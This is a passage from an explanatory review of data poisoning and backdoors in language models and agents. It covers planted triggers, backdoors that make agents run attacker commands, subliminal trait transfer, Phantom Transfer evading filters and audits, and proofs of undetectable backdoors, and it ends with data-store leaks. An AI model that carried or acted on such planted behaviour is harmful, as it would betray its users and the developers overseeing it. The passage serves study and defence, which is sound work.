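Length also complicates the estimate that about 190,000 attempted comments would place 250 documents, because the comments Graf and colleagues planted were only about a thirtieth as long as the experiment's documents. The attacker would need more than six million attempts if the total amount of planted text matters, but 250 short comments might be enough if the number of separate updates matters. We can't tell from the experiment which of these matters, because all its planted documents followed the same recipe.

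Rewriting the data before training would also seriously hinder this particular attack. At the survival rate Graf and colleagues measured for random strings, about three of the 250 documents would survive.

Even a filter that removes 99% of planted documents may not protect a developer, because an attacker can plant 25,000 instead of 250 and still get about 250 through. A useful guarantee would cover a set number of bad examples, because a limit on their percentage allows more of them as the dataset grows. The section on the mathematical argument discusses this kind of guarantee.

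### Cases in which the share matters

An attacker may want to make a model worse in general instead of planting a backdoor. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied this by training matched pairs of language models, one on clean data and one with a known share of corrupted tokens. They measured how much higher the poisoned model's perplexity was on clean text. With ε as the corrupted share, the relative increase Δ roughly followed a power law:

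Δ ≈ *C*ε<sup>*a*</sup>

The constants *C* and *a* varied with the size of the model and the stage of training. Halving the corrupted share halves the damage if *a* is 1 and cuts it to a quarter if *a* is 2.

A standard argument predicts that *a* is 2. Training on clean data brings the parameters to the bottom of a smooth valley in the loss. A small share of bad data moves them a distance proportional to ε, and near the bottom the loss rises with the square of that distance. But the measured exponents were not whole numbers, so some part of this argument must be wrong for real models.

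Halder and colleagues suggest that the cause is rare examples that very strongly influence what a model learns. Limiting the influence of extreme examples keeps out some poison but also discards useful information, and the best compromise depends on the corrupted share. In a simplified model that they solved exactly, *q* describes how common extreme examples are. The damage is proportional to the corrupted share raised to the power *q*/(*q* + 2) when the number of parameters grows in proportion to the data, and 2 − 2/*q* when data are plentiful. With *q* = 4, cutting the corrupted share a hundredfold would reduce the damage about 22-fold in the first case and 1,000-fold in the second, compared with 10,000-fold under the standard argument. They present the connection to real language models as a hypothesis.

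A smaller share of bad data does less harm to a model's general quality, but even a very small share does some. This fits the explanation for the 250-document result. Every clean document helps a model write ordinary English, which helps offset the corrupted data, but clean documents rarely contain a secret trigger, so they do little to offset what the model learns about it.

The share of bad data can matter for planted behaviours too. In an earlier study, Rando and Tramèr poisoned the human preference ratings that developers use in fine-tuning. They needed to poison at least about 5% of the ratings to create a backdoor that worked for all harmful requests. The percentage also matters in Phantom Transfer, an attack covered in the next section.

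### Clean data that strengthen a backdoor

Diluting planted data can even help the attacker. In the simplest example from *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) used a small program that recognises handwritten digits. They fine-tuned it on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label "7", together with correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they added the patch to new pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the program labelled only 9.8% of them as 7. The figure rose to 60.5% when the training data also included 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch.

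The planted pictures alone don't show whether the label 7 depends on the patch or on the shape of the digit. Clean pictures of the same digits rule out the shape, which leaves the patch. Adding the same number of clean pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 had no such effect, and the rate fell slightly, to 6.2%.

Language models behaved similarly. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model, on 600 requests from a user called Michael, each answered with an obsolete bird name from a 19th-century book. The model then answered unrelated questions from Michael in a 19th-century manner 8.1% of the time. When they added 20,000 examples in which other users received bird names still in use, the rate was 71.9%.

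They propose a simple formula for how much of the planted behaviour a model shows when the trigger is present. Here *n*<sub>p</sub> is the number of planted examples, *n*<sub>c</sub> the number of clean ones, and *q* (unrelated to the *q* above) measures how closely the clean examples resemble the planted ones, from 0 to 1:

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*<sub>p</sub> + *c*/(*a* + *qn*<sub>c</sub>))

The constants *a* and *c* describe how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, and 5,000 planted examples, *L* is about 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matched clean examples. In an experiment with the same numbers of examples, where the planted behaviour was answering Michael in German, the measured rates were 0% and 72%.

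Adding more clean data can't raise *L* above 77% in this example, because the term *c*/*n*<sub>p</sub> depends only on the number of planted examples. With few planted examples, that term keeps *L* low. In the experiments, Qwen3-8B also needed at least about 500 planted examples to learn the German backdoor when there were 100,000 clean ones.

A developer therefore can't test a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone, because a batch that appears harmless in such a test could produce a backdoor when mixed with similar clean data. These results don't show that clean data generally make poisoning worse. Unrelated data usually had little effect or weakened the behaviour, and the researchers tested only fine-tuning, mostly on two small language models. The refusals in the fine-tuning experiment by Souly and colleagues may have provided the same kind of contrast.

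### Planted behaviour in systems that act

A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is a nuisance, but a backdoor is more serious in an agent, a system in which a model can run commands, edit files or use other programs. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether text planted in pretraining data could make an agent run an attacker's command. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which up to 0.1% was planted. They then turned each model into an agent through several stages of fine-tuning on clean data.

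The backdoor survived. The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at every test request and counted a success if any attempt contained the command. With the more effective of two trigger types, the success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. With the other type, the largest model reached only 10.5%. The agents almost never produced the command without a trigger, and they did as well as unpoisoned ones on ordinary tasks, so a standard test of ability would not have exposed them.

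These attacks used far more planted text than the gibberish experiment. A share of 0.1% was about 100 million tokens, roughly 240 times the 420,000 tokens in 250 of the gibberish documents. When Hu and colleagues reduced the share to 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, the weaker trigger's success rate on the largest model fell to 1.4%, compared with 20% in a matching run at the full share. The 1.4% figure comes from a single run and allows 32 attempts per request. So ten times as many documents as in the gibberish experiment had a much weaker effect, though the behaviour was harder and also had to survive fine-tuning.

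Attackers can also intervene after pretraining. *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft security article by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), warns that poisoned fine-tuning datasets and poisoned copies of models can let attackers run code on other people's machines. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a more detailed study with three of the same authors, examines an attacker who fine-tunes an open model for programming work, plants a backdoor in the process and publishes the result for others to download.

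Small amounts of planted data did not work well here. The researchers started with about 2,400 clean examples and added planted ones. When they added 240 or fewer, at most 10% of the number of clean examples, the backdoor never worked on unfamiliar software projects. At 25%, it worked in 33% to 63% of trials, depending on the model and the type of attack, and at 50%, it worked in 84% to 95%. On tasks like those in the training data, it worked at least 86% of the time at both 25% and 50%. Testing only on familiar tasks would therefore have overstated how well the backdoor works on new ones.

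Neither study of agents varied the amount of clean data while keeping the number of planted examples fixed, so they can't show whether the number or the share matters more for these behaviours. Syros and colleagues caution against comparing their percentages with Hu and colleagues', since one study counts examples of whole programming tasks and the other counts pretraining tokens.

The distinction makes little difference to someone who downloads a finished model. In the study by Syros and colleagues, the attacker controls the entire fine-tuning dataset and can use as many planted examples as the backdoor needs. Further training on ordinary programming tasks did not remove the backdoor. In the smaller of the two models, with 4 billion parameters, the attack's success rate rose from 94.8% to 96.2% after that training. The model's score on one set of practical tasks also rose above that of the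 original model, so a user choosing between them by that score would pick the poisoned version.

Both research teams recommend limiting what an agent can do, for instance by running it in an isolated environment with few permissions. Hu and colleagues also suggest requiring a person's approval for risky commands. These measures leave the backdoor in place but reduce the damage it can cause.

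## Planted data that inspection of the dataset does not find

Most developers would rather find planted data before training than limit the damage afterwards. The obvious way to do this is to inspect the dataset and remove whatever looks wrong, and software has to do most of the inspecting. Inspection by software works well when the planted examples contain something odd, but much less well when each one is an ordinary, correct answer.

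### What filters look for

The simplest filters count words. For each word *w*, the program divides its frequency *f* in the suspect dataset by its frequency in a dataset that the developer trusts:

Ratio(*w*) = *f*<sub>suspect</sub>(*w*) / *f*<sub>trusted</sub>(*w*)

The filter then removes every example that contains a word with a ratio above a cut-off. Other filters remove text with very high perplexity, and would probably remove the random tokens in the 250-document experiment.

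Some filters look for statistical outliers. A small model turns each example into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists, and the filter searches for examples that lie far from the rest or form their own cluster. Developers can also have a language model judge each example, which is slower but can take meaning into account.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Phantom Transfer* that these methods do stop crude attacks. In one published dataset, the planted examples contain the invented word "BadMagick". A word-frequency filter caught all of them and removed nothing else. A language-model judge also caught them all, along with 6% of the other examples, which had different problems. A judge could also find subtler attacks when the researchers told it how they worked. In one test, the name of a flower secretly stood for the answer to a multiple-choice question.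 Given the codebook, the judge removed all 1,035 coded examples and kept all 1,035 ordinary ones.

Planted examples don't need an odd word, though. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10 planted ones, in which a poem or story mentioned a chosen year, animal, place or name. When asked for new poems, 11 of the 12 models included the planted item more than 70% of the time under whichever version of the attack worked best on that model. The average over all versions was 38.8%, and the item appeared in under 0.5% of answers to unrelated tasks. A poem that mentions a year would hardly attract attention, but the researchers' claim that their planted examples are indistinguishable from harmless ones seems too strong for the versions that repeat a place name five times in capitals.

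### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that training data can pass on a trait without mentioning it, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard answers that contain anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers and ask it to name its favourite animal. After this training on numbers alone, students often name cats far more than they did before.

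Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about this, which Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*. If teacher and student start from the same parameters, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher. A simplified version of the argument is short. Let *d* be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait, and let *J* be a table of how strongly each parameter affects each output for some unrelated prompt. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *Jd*. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's parameters by η*J*<sup>T</sup>*Jd*, and the overlap between that step and *d* is:

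*d* · (η*J*<sup>T</sup>*Jd*) = η‖*Jd*‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the step never takes the student further from the trait, whatever the prompt was about. This argument applies only indirectly to the cat experiment, where the trait comes from an instruction and the teacher's parameters are unchanged. But such an instruction has much the same effect as adding a fixed vector to the model's internal signals, according to research cited in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), and the student learns to reproduce that vector.

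Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues consider it a fragile by-product of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the parameters. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. One student model named wolves 50.4% of the time under the instructions it had trained with, but no more than 19.9% under two alternatives. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) later reported the effect without LoRA, in a small model with 160 million parameters.

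The trait also passed from teacher to student when the two models had started from different parameters and seen their pretraining data in a different order. Earlier attempts at transfer between different models had mostly failed, including those between the Qwen and OLMo model families in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026). The effect was much weaker between different models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students showed the trait more strongly than every comparison student, typically by 35.3 percentage points. When both starting parameters and data order differed, 19% did, typically by 0.8 percentage points.

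Tang and colleagues tested what carried the trait by replacing the teacher's numbers with random ones that preserved only how often each number occurred. Between 40% and 92% of the effect remained in three versions of the small model, and between 5% and 36% remained in another family of models. The trace can therefore be as slight as a small excess of certain numbers, and an inspector would have to know which numbers to look for.

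Backdoors can also spread this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student partly learned a backdoor that made it use French when a particular name appeared, even though it was trained on number lists that contained neither names nor French. An attacker may not have to create any text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that only selects existing examples, based on how well they agree with a biased teacher.

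### Phantom Transfer and eleven defences

The study by Draganov and colleagues, first released in February 2026 and since revised, tested something closer to normal practice than fine-tuning a chatbot on lists of random numbers, which few developers would do. In the study's scenario, a developer who wants a model to give short answers fine-tunes it on requests from Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000, paired with concise answers from another model, the teacher. The researchers had instructed the teacher to favour Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom, and had then removed every answer in which they could detect the preference. One of the remaining pro-UK examples asks what an API is and answers "A software intermediary." Except where noted below, the biased teacher wrote every answer in the dataset.

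Draganov and colleagues trained four students: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B. They then asked each one about 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favourite religion". Students trained on data from Gemma-3 named the target in 51% of answers on average, compared with under 1% after training on clean data. Shared parameters can't explain this result, since most of the students belonged to other model families. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models pick up similar associations in pretraining, so slight habits of wording point different models to the same target. They have not identified those habits.

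The researchers tested two levels of defence. In the basic one, the defender suspected poisoning but did not know the method or the target. In the other, the defender knew both. The table gives the average for the four targets when GPT-4.1 Mini was trained on the data that remained after each defence.

| Defence | What the defender had to go on | Target named |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 63% |
| Remove a random tenth | Nothing (a control) | 60% |
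| Word frequency | Ordinary Alpaca answers | 63% |
| Word frequency, informed | A clean version of the same dataset | 61% |
| Language-model judge | Themes it found suspicious in 1,000 examples | 54% |
| Language-model judge, informed | The target, the method, the teacher and some overt examples | 50% |
| Paraphrase every answer | Nothing | 33% |
| Activation Clustering | Statistical outliers | 50% |
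| Spectral Signatures | Statistical outliers | 63% |
| SPECTRE | Statistical outliers | 58% |
| Isolation Forest | Statistical outliers | 57% |
| Trained classifier | Thousands of known planted examples | 32% |

The filters removed very few of the planted examples. The informed judge flagged 1.4% to 5.8% of them, depending on the target, and the word filters flagged 4.1% to 5.4%. On clean data, the basic judge flagged 7.8% and the basic word filter 3.6%, so the flags had little to do with the poison. Many of the examples the word filter removed simply contained computer code.

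This is partly because the attackers had already screened the data with the same judge model and similar information about the target, so the informed judge was largely repeating their search. Real attackers could also screen their data this way. A developer with a much stronger judge than the attacker's might do better, but the study did not test that. It also did not formally test whether human readers would notice anything.

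Most of the differences in the table are too small to mean much, because the researchers usually trained only one model per condition. OLMo-2 named Stalin in 2% of answers with no defence and in 35% after a random tenth of the data had been removed, which can only be chance. Paraphrasing does seem to help. The average across all four students fell to 36% with paraphrasing, compared with 56% for the random control.

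The trained classifier sorted examples into five classes, clean data and the four targets. It was right 30% to 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The planted answers therefore contain some trace of the target, but it is usually too faint to identify in a single short answer. Using the classifier as a filter eliminated the preference for Stalin but left the others at 34% to 56%. A real defender would not have thousands of labelled examples of the attack to train it on.

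The attack worked unevenly, and neither an attacker nor a defender could be sure in advance which targets would succeed. Data from GPT-4.1 worked less well than data from Gemma-3, averaging 37%, and almost never produced a preference for Stalin. Among three further students, Qwen3-14B named Reagan in 96% of answers but Catholicism in only 12%, while Gemma-4-12B named Reagan in 6% and Catholicism in 38%. When the researchers tried 30 public figures on a larger Gemma-3 model, the rate rose by 10 percentage points or more for only 11 of them. It rose by 54 points for Neil Armstrong and not at all for Pablo Picasso.

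### The share of planted data, and why there is no single threshold

Draganov and colleagues also mixed planted examples with clean ones, using Catholicism as the target and Gemma-3 as the student. Planting 2,000 of 5,000 examples worked as well as planting 4,000 of 10,000. Both datasets were 40% planted, so the result followed the percentage of planted examples rather than their number. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, found that a nearly constant number of documents was enough at every dataset size.

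The difference probably comes from the trigger, which kept clean documents from diluting the gibberish backdoor. The basic form of Phantom Transfer has no trigger. Its clean and planted examples are short answers to the same kinds of request, and each clean one moves the student model's wording back towards normal.

A developer can't combine the two results into one safe limit. A cap of 1% would have allowed the gibberish backdoor, which needed a far smaller share. A cap of 100 documents would have stopped that backdoor, but it would be stricter than necessary for Phantom Transfer if dilution works as well in large datasets as it did in these small ones. In the poem experiment, ten planted examples, or 1% of the data, were enough to cause trouble. The right limit depends on the behaviour, the presence of a trigger and the stage of training, none of which the developer knows for an undiscovered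 attack.

Even within Phantom Transfer, the percentage of planted answers does not by itself determine how strongly they affect the student model. With 5,000 planted answers to open-ended requests, such as telling a story, the student named Catholicism more than half the time, but with as many answers to moderately open requests, the rate stayed below 20%. The comparison of percentages also covers only a doubling of the dataset, for one target and one student.

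Any limit would also require the developer to count the planted examples, which is impossible if inspection can't find them. Adding clean data can weaken the attack without counting, but the developer needs a large supply of data known to be clean.

### Audits of the finished model

If inspection of the dataset finds nothing, the developer can still examine the model trained on it. Draganov and colleagues tried this with models that had a planted preference for Reagan. Petri, an automated auditing system in which one language model interrogates another, gave them scores close to those of an unpoisoned Gemma-3. Direct questions about the model's favourite thing or its loyalties were more effective, leading a judge to conclude that something was off in every evaluation of the poisoned models, compared with 30% for the unpoisoned one. The judge was much worse at identifying what was wrong, and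 for two of the four models it never mentioned Reagan.

The researchers also made a backdoored version that favoured Catholicism mainly when the question mentioned Reagan. Direct questioning raised suspicion in 80% of evaluations for Gemma-3 but in 20% or less for the other three models, compared with 10% for the unpoisoned model. The questions did not contain the trigger, so they were unlikely to draw strange answers from most of the models.

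An auditor who also has the model from before fine-tuning can compare it with the fine-tuned one. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, first look for the tasks on which the two models' next-token probabilities differ most. They then search the fine-tuned model's answers to those tasks for recurring phrases that the original model never produced. They tested the method on 216 models poisoned in the same way as the poem-writing ones. It raised few false alarms on clean models and worked best where the attack had worked well. The auditor needs a list of candidate tasks that includes the affected one. The planted content must also show up as a repeated phrase, and a general bias in favor of a country might not.

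Egan and colleagues look for an unknown trait in the parameters. They fine-tune the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher and record how the parameters change each time. Skills vary between datasets, because a coding dataset and a dialogue dataset teach different things, but a trait of the teacher should appear in all of them to much the same degree. If Δ̄ is the average change and *S* measures how much the changes vary in each direction, their estimate of the trait is proportional to:

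*S*<sup>−1</sup>Δ̄

The method gives most weight to directions in which the changes agree. Exaggerating such a direction makes the model bring up the trait in unrelated conversations, so that a person can recognise it, and removing the direction suppresses the trait. The method recovered planted animal preferences with almost no loss of performance on the tasks. However, it always returns some direction, even when there is no trait to find, so someone has to interpret the result. It also requires several datasets known to come from the same teacher, and therefore some record of where the data came from.

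### Backdoors that no practical test can detect

Experiments like these can't rule out that someone will build a better detector, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that nobody can for certain backdoors. The paper gives the example of a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The model passes the bank's accuracy tests, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it tell any applicant which minor details to change, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves the loan.

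Their definition of "undetectable" comes from cryptography. Let *D* be any test that runs in a practical amount of time (formally, polynomial time) and labels a model suspicious or not. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such test, the difference

|Pr[*D* flags the backdoored model] − Pr[*D* flags an honest model]|

is negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the problem grows.

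The first theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse and which much of cryptography depends on. Under that assumption, a trainer can backdoor any classifier in a way that nobody can detect by submitting inputs and looking at the outputs. The altered model checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature for the rest and changes its answer if it is. Producing a valid signature without the key is infeasible, so a tester will essentially never find an input that activates the backdoor. Someone who examined the model's internals might still notice the signature check.

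The second theorem closes that gap for one simple kind of model, which passes its input through one layer of randomly chosen cosine functions. Training adjusts only how the model combines their outputs. If certain problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids, called lattice problems, are hard, then even a tester who sees every parameter and all the training data can't distinguish a backdoored model from one trained honestly. The trainer uses exactly the data and algorithm that the customer specified and tampers only with the random numbers. A similar result holds for another type of network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption, but neither result covers language models, in which training adjusts many layers.

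The adversary in both theorems is a dishonest trainer. Inspecting the dataset is useless against such a trainer because the data is clean. Someone who only contributes data to an honest developer controls neither the parameters nor the random numbers, so the theorems don't show that poisoned data can plant an undetectable backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues thought poisoned data probably couldn't do so, given the statistical defences that already existed.

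*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) has since proved a related limit on what poisoned data can do. Suppose an attacker plants a backdoor using only the labels of the planted examples to show which inputs are triggers. The model then has to learn the trigger rule from those examples, and a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training to learn it too. A rule too complex for the defender to learn this way is therefore also too complex for the attacker to plant.

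That is reassuring only for a defender who can get the labelled examples, perhaps from an investigation after an attack. The result is about working out the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It doesn't show that the defences against Phantom Transfer should have succeeded, and the 2022 theorems don't explain why those defences failed.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) argues that a defender may not need to detect a backdoor to remove it. The paper compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there were none.

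The idea comes from older work on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 (keeping only the last two digits) but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs, and you need 37 + 45. You pick a random number, say 20, and use the program to compute 37 + 20 = 57 and 45 − 20 = 25, then 57 + 25 = 82. Each attempt uses the program three times, so it goes wrong at most about 45% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the program gets 37 + 45 wrong when computing it directly.

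A similar method works when the quantity to be predicted depends almost linearly on the model's inputs. To get a prediction for a suspicious input, the defender picks two random points on a straight line through it, chosen so that each looks like an ordinary input. The defender queries the model at those two points and extrapolates from the answers to the suspicious input, then repeats this many times and takes the median. The defender never queries the model at the suspicious input itself, so an attacker gains nothing by corrupting the model's answer for that one input. However, the basic method can multiply the model's errors by about 20 times the number of input variables.

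The guarantee requires the model to be accurate on ordinary inputs and the correct answers to follow a suitable pattern, such as a nearly linear function or a low-degree polynomial. A defender can check the first condition with a modest sample but usually has to assume the second. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models.

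The Phantom Transfer study roughly attempted the same thing by paraphrasing the whole dataset, which changed every answer without trying to identify the planted ones. This reduced the effect more than most of the filters did, but no theorem guarantees that it works. The 2024 proofs depend on knowing how the correct answer to one input relates to the correct answers to others, and nobody has such a rule for a request to tell a story.

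## Leaks from data stores and suppliers, and training that leaves data in place

The obvious way to keep data secret is to encrypt the files and give access only to people who need them. The tools for this are decades old and work as well on training data as on payroll records. In some well-documented leaks, people used the tools badly. In others, so many people had copies of the data that no single set of controls could have protected them all.

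### A download link that opened a whole account

In July 2020, AI researchers at Microsoft put a download link for some image-recognition models on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The files were in a private account on Azure, Microsoft's storage service. The link contained a SAS token, a signed string that gives anyone who has it access to the account. Whoever creates a token chooses which files it covers, what people can do with them and when it expires.

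This token gave access to the whole account. According to *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, by Wiz, the cloud security company that found the link, the account held 38 terabytes of private files besides the models. They included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. The token was due to expire in October 2021, but someone then extended it to October 2051. Microsoft cancelled it in June 2023, two days after Wiz reported it, by which time the exposure had lasted nearly three years.

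Microsoft (2023) found that no customer data were exposed. But the token also let visitors overwrite files, and the models were stored in a format that can run hidden code when someone opens the file. An attacker could have replaced the models and infected the computers of everyone who followed Microsoft's download instructions.

Encrypting the stored files would not have helped, because the storage service decrypts them for anyone with a valid token. Microsoft's own scanner had flagged the link, but the finding was wrongly marked as a false alarm. Microsoft recommends that such links expire within an hour, which doesn't suit a link in public download instructions. Wiz's advice to keep anything shared with outsiders in a separate account seems more practical, since a link that grants too much access would then expose only files that were meant to be shared.

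### Suppliers that work for several developers

Developers hire other companies to find people who write, label and rate examples for fine-tuning. One of the largest, Scale AI, managed projects for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* summarises an investigation by Business Insider, whose reporters read thousands of pages in 85 such documents. At least seven of the documents were confidential instruction manuals for Google's projects.

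Anyone with the link could also edit some of the documents. In principle, a stranger could have altered the training data by changing the labellers' instructions, without editing the dataset directly.

It is hard to tell how much this harmed Scale. OpenAI was phasing out its work with the company at about that time, but *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) links the decision to Meta's investment in Scale.

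Mercor, a company that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data, had a more serious breach in March 2026. It used LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI services. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that a hacking group planted code in LiteLLM that collected login credentials. The code was removed within hours of its discovery, but Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) dates the intruder's access to 24–30 March. Stolen credentials keep working until someone replaces them, which may explain why the access lasted for days.

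The amount stolen is disputed. An extortion gang claimed up to four terabytes and published samples, including two videos that appeared to show contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*, a law firm's page about one of the resulting lawsuits, gives the breakdown alleged in the complaint:

- about 3 terabytes of video and identity checks, including interview recordings and government identity documents
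- 939 gigabytes of source code and internal systems data
- 211 gigabytes of candidate records, such as résumés and Social Security numbers

Mercor (2026) says that "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected, but gives no number. The two accounts may be compatible. Three terabytes is roughly 3,000 hours of video, which could come from a few thousand people. But the candidate records take up much less space per person and could cover far more people.

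Mercor offered those affected two years of free credit monitoring. It also said that all frontier labs had increased their work with it, but Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta had ended its work with the company. Both can be true only if Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab. Dina's (2026) *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* reports that by July, Mercor was in talks to raise money at a valuation of $20 billion, double its October valuation. If the deal went through at that price, other suppliers would have little reason to expect a similar breach to ruin them.

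The leak at Mercor began with an ordinary security failure, but the damage also depended on how much data the company had collected in one place. Mercor says the breach had little effect on its customers' information because many customers work on their own platforms.

A 2026 breach at Fireworks AI, which helps companies use open models, affected several customers at once because their data was similarly concentrated. According to Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* (2026), intruders used Fireworks AI's stolen credentials to get into Uber's account and took personal information about at least 7,870 people. The breach also exposed AI chat transcripts from some customers of Notion, which makes note-taking software.

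Sometimes the people reading private data have permission to read it. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, based on leaked documents, that people read ChatGPT users' conversations to help improve OpenAI's models, and that these conversations can include sensitive personal information. Access controls keep out people without permission but don't reduce the number who have it. Cox's outlet, 404 Media, also saw real prompts, so some users' text had already reached people beyond its intended readers.

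### Data that no lock covered

Web data are already public when developers collect them, even when they include things that were supposed to be secret. Leon (2025), of the security company Truffle Security, searched a December 2024 Common Crawl archive of 2.67 billion web pages for passwords and API keys, the codes that programs use to log in to online services. *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* reports 11,908 that still worked, found on 2.76 million pages, or about one in a thousand of those searched.

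Web developers had typed the keys into code that every visitor's browser downloads, when they should have kept them on the server. One key appeared 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains. Nearly 1,500 of the keys were for Mailchimp, a mass-email service, and attackers could have used them for phishing or data theft.

Despite the title, the search covered Common Crawl, not the dataset DeepSeek made from it. Many of the keys were in web forms and scripts, and the text extraction developers normally use probably removes much of that material. Leon is also concerned that models learn from such pages to write passwords into code. They can learn this from expired and made-up keys too, so removing only the working ones would not prevent it.

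Contacting about 12,000 website owners was impractical, so the researchers worked with the most affected service providers, which cancelled or replaced several thousand keys. A cancelled key is useless in every copy of the archive, including copies that nobody knows about.

In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) examined CommonPool, the 12.8 billion captioned pictures released with DataComp. They found credit card and passport numbers, and they estimate that at least 136,000 of the pictures show résumés. People can replace a leaked card number but not their face or employment history.

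The collection's makers had warned that it very likely contained sensitive data, and they provided software that blurs faces during download. The software detected about 90.5% of faces in the makers' own test, but Hong and colleagues estimate that it misses at least 100 million pictures of real faces. Users can also turn the blurring off, and the list of face positions that the software needs makes it easier to cut the faces out and collect them.

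By the time of the study, people had downloaded the DataComp datasets 2.2 million times, so fixing the original list would not fix the copies. CommonPool is a list of web addresses, and its makers don't store the pictures. When someone found their medical records in LAION-5B, which has the same structure, one of its makers replied that the website hosting the records was responsible.

Hong and colleagues argue that this was a leak even though the pictures were already online, citing the legal idea of practical obscurity. A résumé on a forgotten website is technically public, but few people will ever find it. Putting it in a searchable collection removes that protection. European data protection law covers personal data even when they are publicly accessible, while California's privacy law excludes much of what people have made public themselves.

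### Signatures, provenance records and supplier checks

In joint guidance published in May 2025, the Australian Cyber Security Centre, the NSA and other agencies recommend encrypting data, controlling access to it and keeping a signed record of every change.

To create a digital signature, the publisher combines a secret key with the file's hash, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If the file changes, the check fails, and nobody can produce a new valid signature without the secret key. The agencies want the original dataset signed, and every later revision signed by the person who made it. If a developer permanently crops or resizes a picture, they should store the result as a new entry with a note of the change.

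These entries go into an append-only ledger, a record that people can add to but not rewrite. A common design gives each entry a hash that also covers the previous entry's hash:

*h*<sub>i</sub> = *H*(*h*<sub>i−1</sub>, entry<sub>i</sub>)

Here *H* is the hash function. Changing an old entry would change every hash after it, so anyone who had kept a recent hash would notice. Before each training run, the developer should verify the database's certificate and stop if the check fails.

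Signatures could have protected the people downloading Microsoft's models if the secret key was stored elsewhere and those people checked the signatures. Signatures would not have stopped anyone from reading the private files. Like hashes, they also can't reveal a comment that someone planted on a web page before the crawl. Signed records are probably most useful where many known people edit the same data, as at a labelling company, because an investigator can trace a bad example to the account that added it.

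An append-only record also conflicts with deletion, and the agencies acknowledge that developers may need to remove older material. One solution is to keep only hashes in the ledger and store the data separately, so that developers can erase them. Erasing the data does not remove their influence from a model already trained on them, which a later section covers.

The agencies also advise buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free from known compromised data. Such a certificate would not rule out undetected compromises. The supplier of a Phantom Transfer dataset could have run every filter in that study and still signed the certificate honestly.

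In a report for the Atlantic Council, Sherman compares the risks to AI data with existing security practice and concludes that access controls, continuous monitoring and encryption are enough for many of those risks. The Microsoft and Scale leaks support that view. The gaps he identifies are poisoning and backdoors planted through the data or the model's design.

He also urges organisations to investigate their suppliers. For Mercor's customers, that would have meant checking a free software library that Mercor used. Mercor says it has since audited all such software. A developer that trains on web text can't check the tens of millions of hosts in a single crawl in a similar way.

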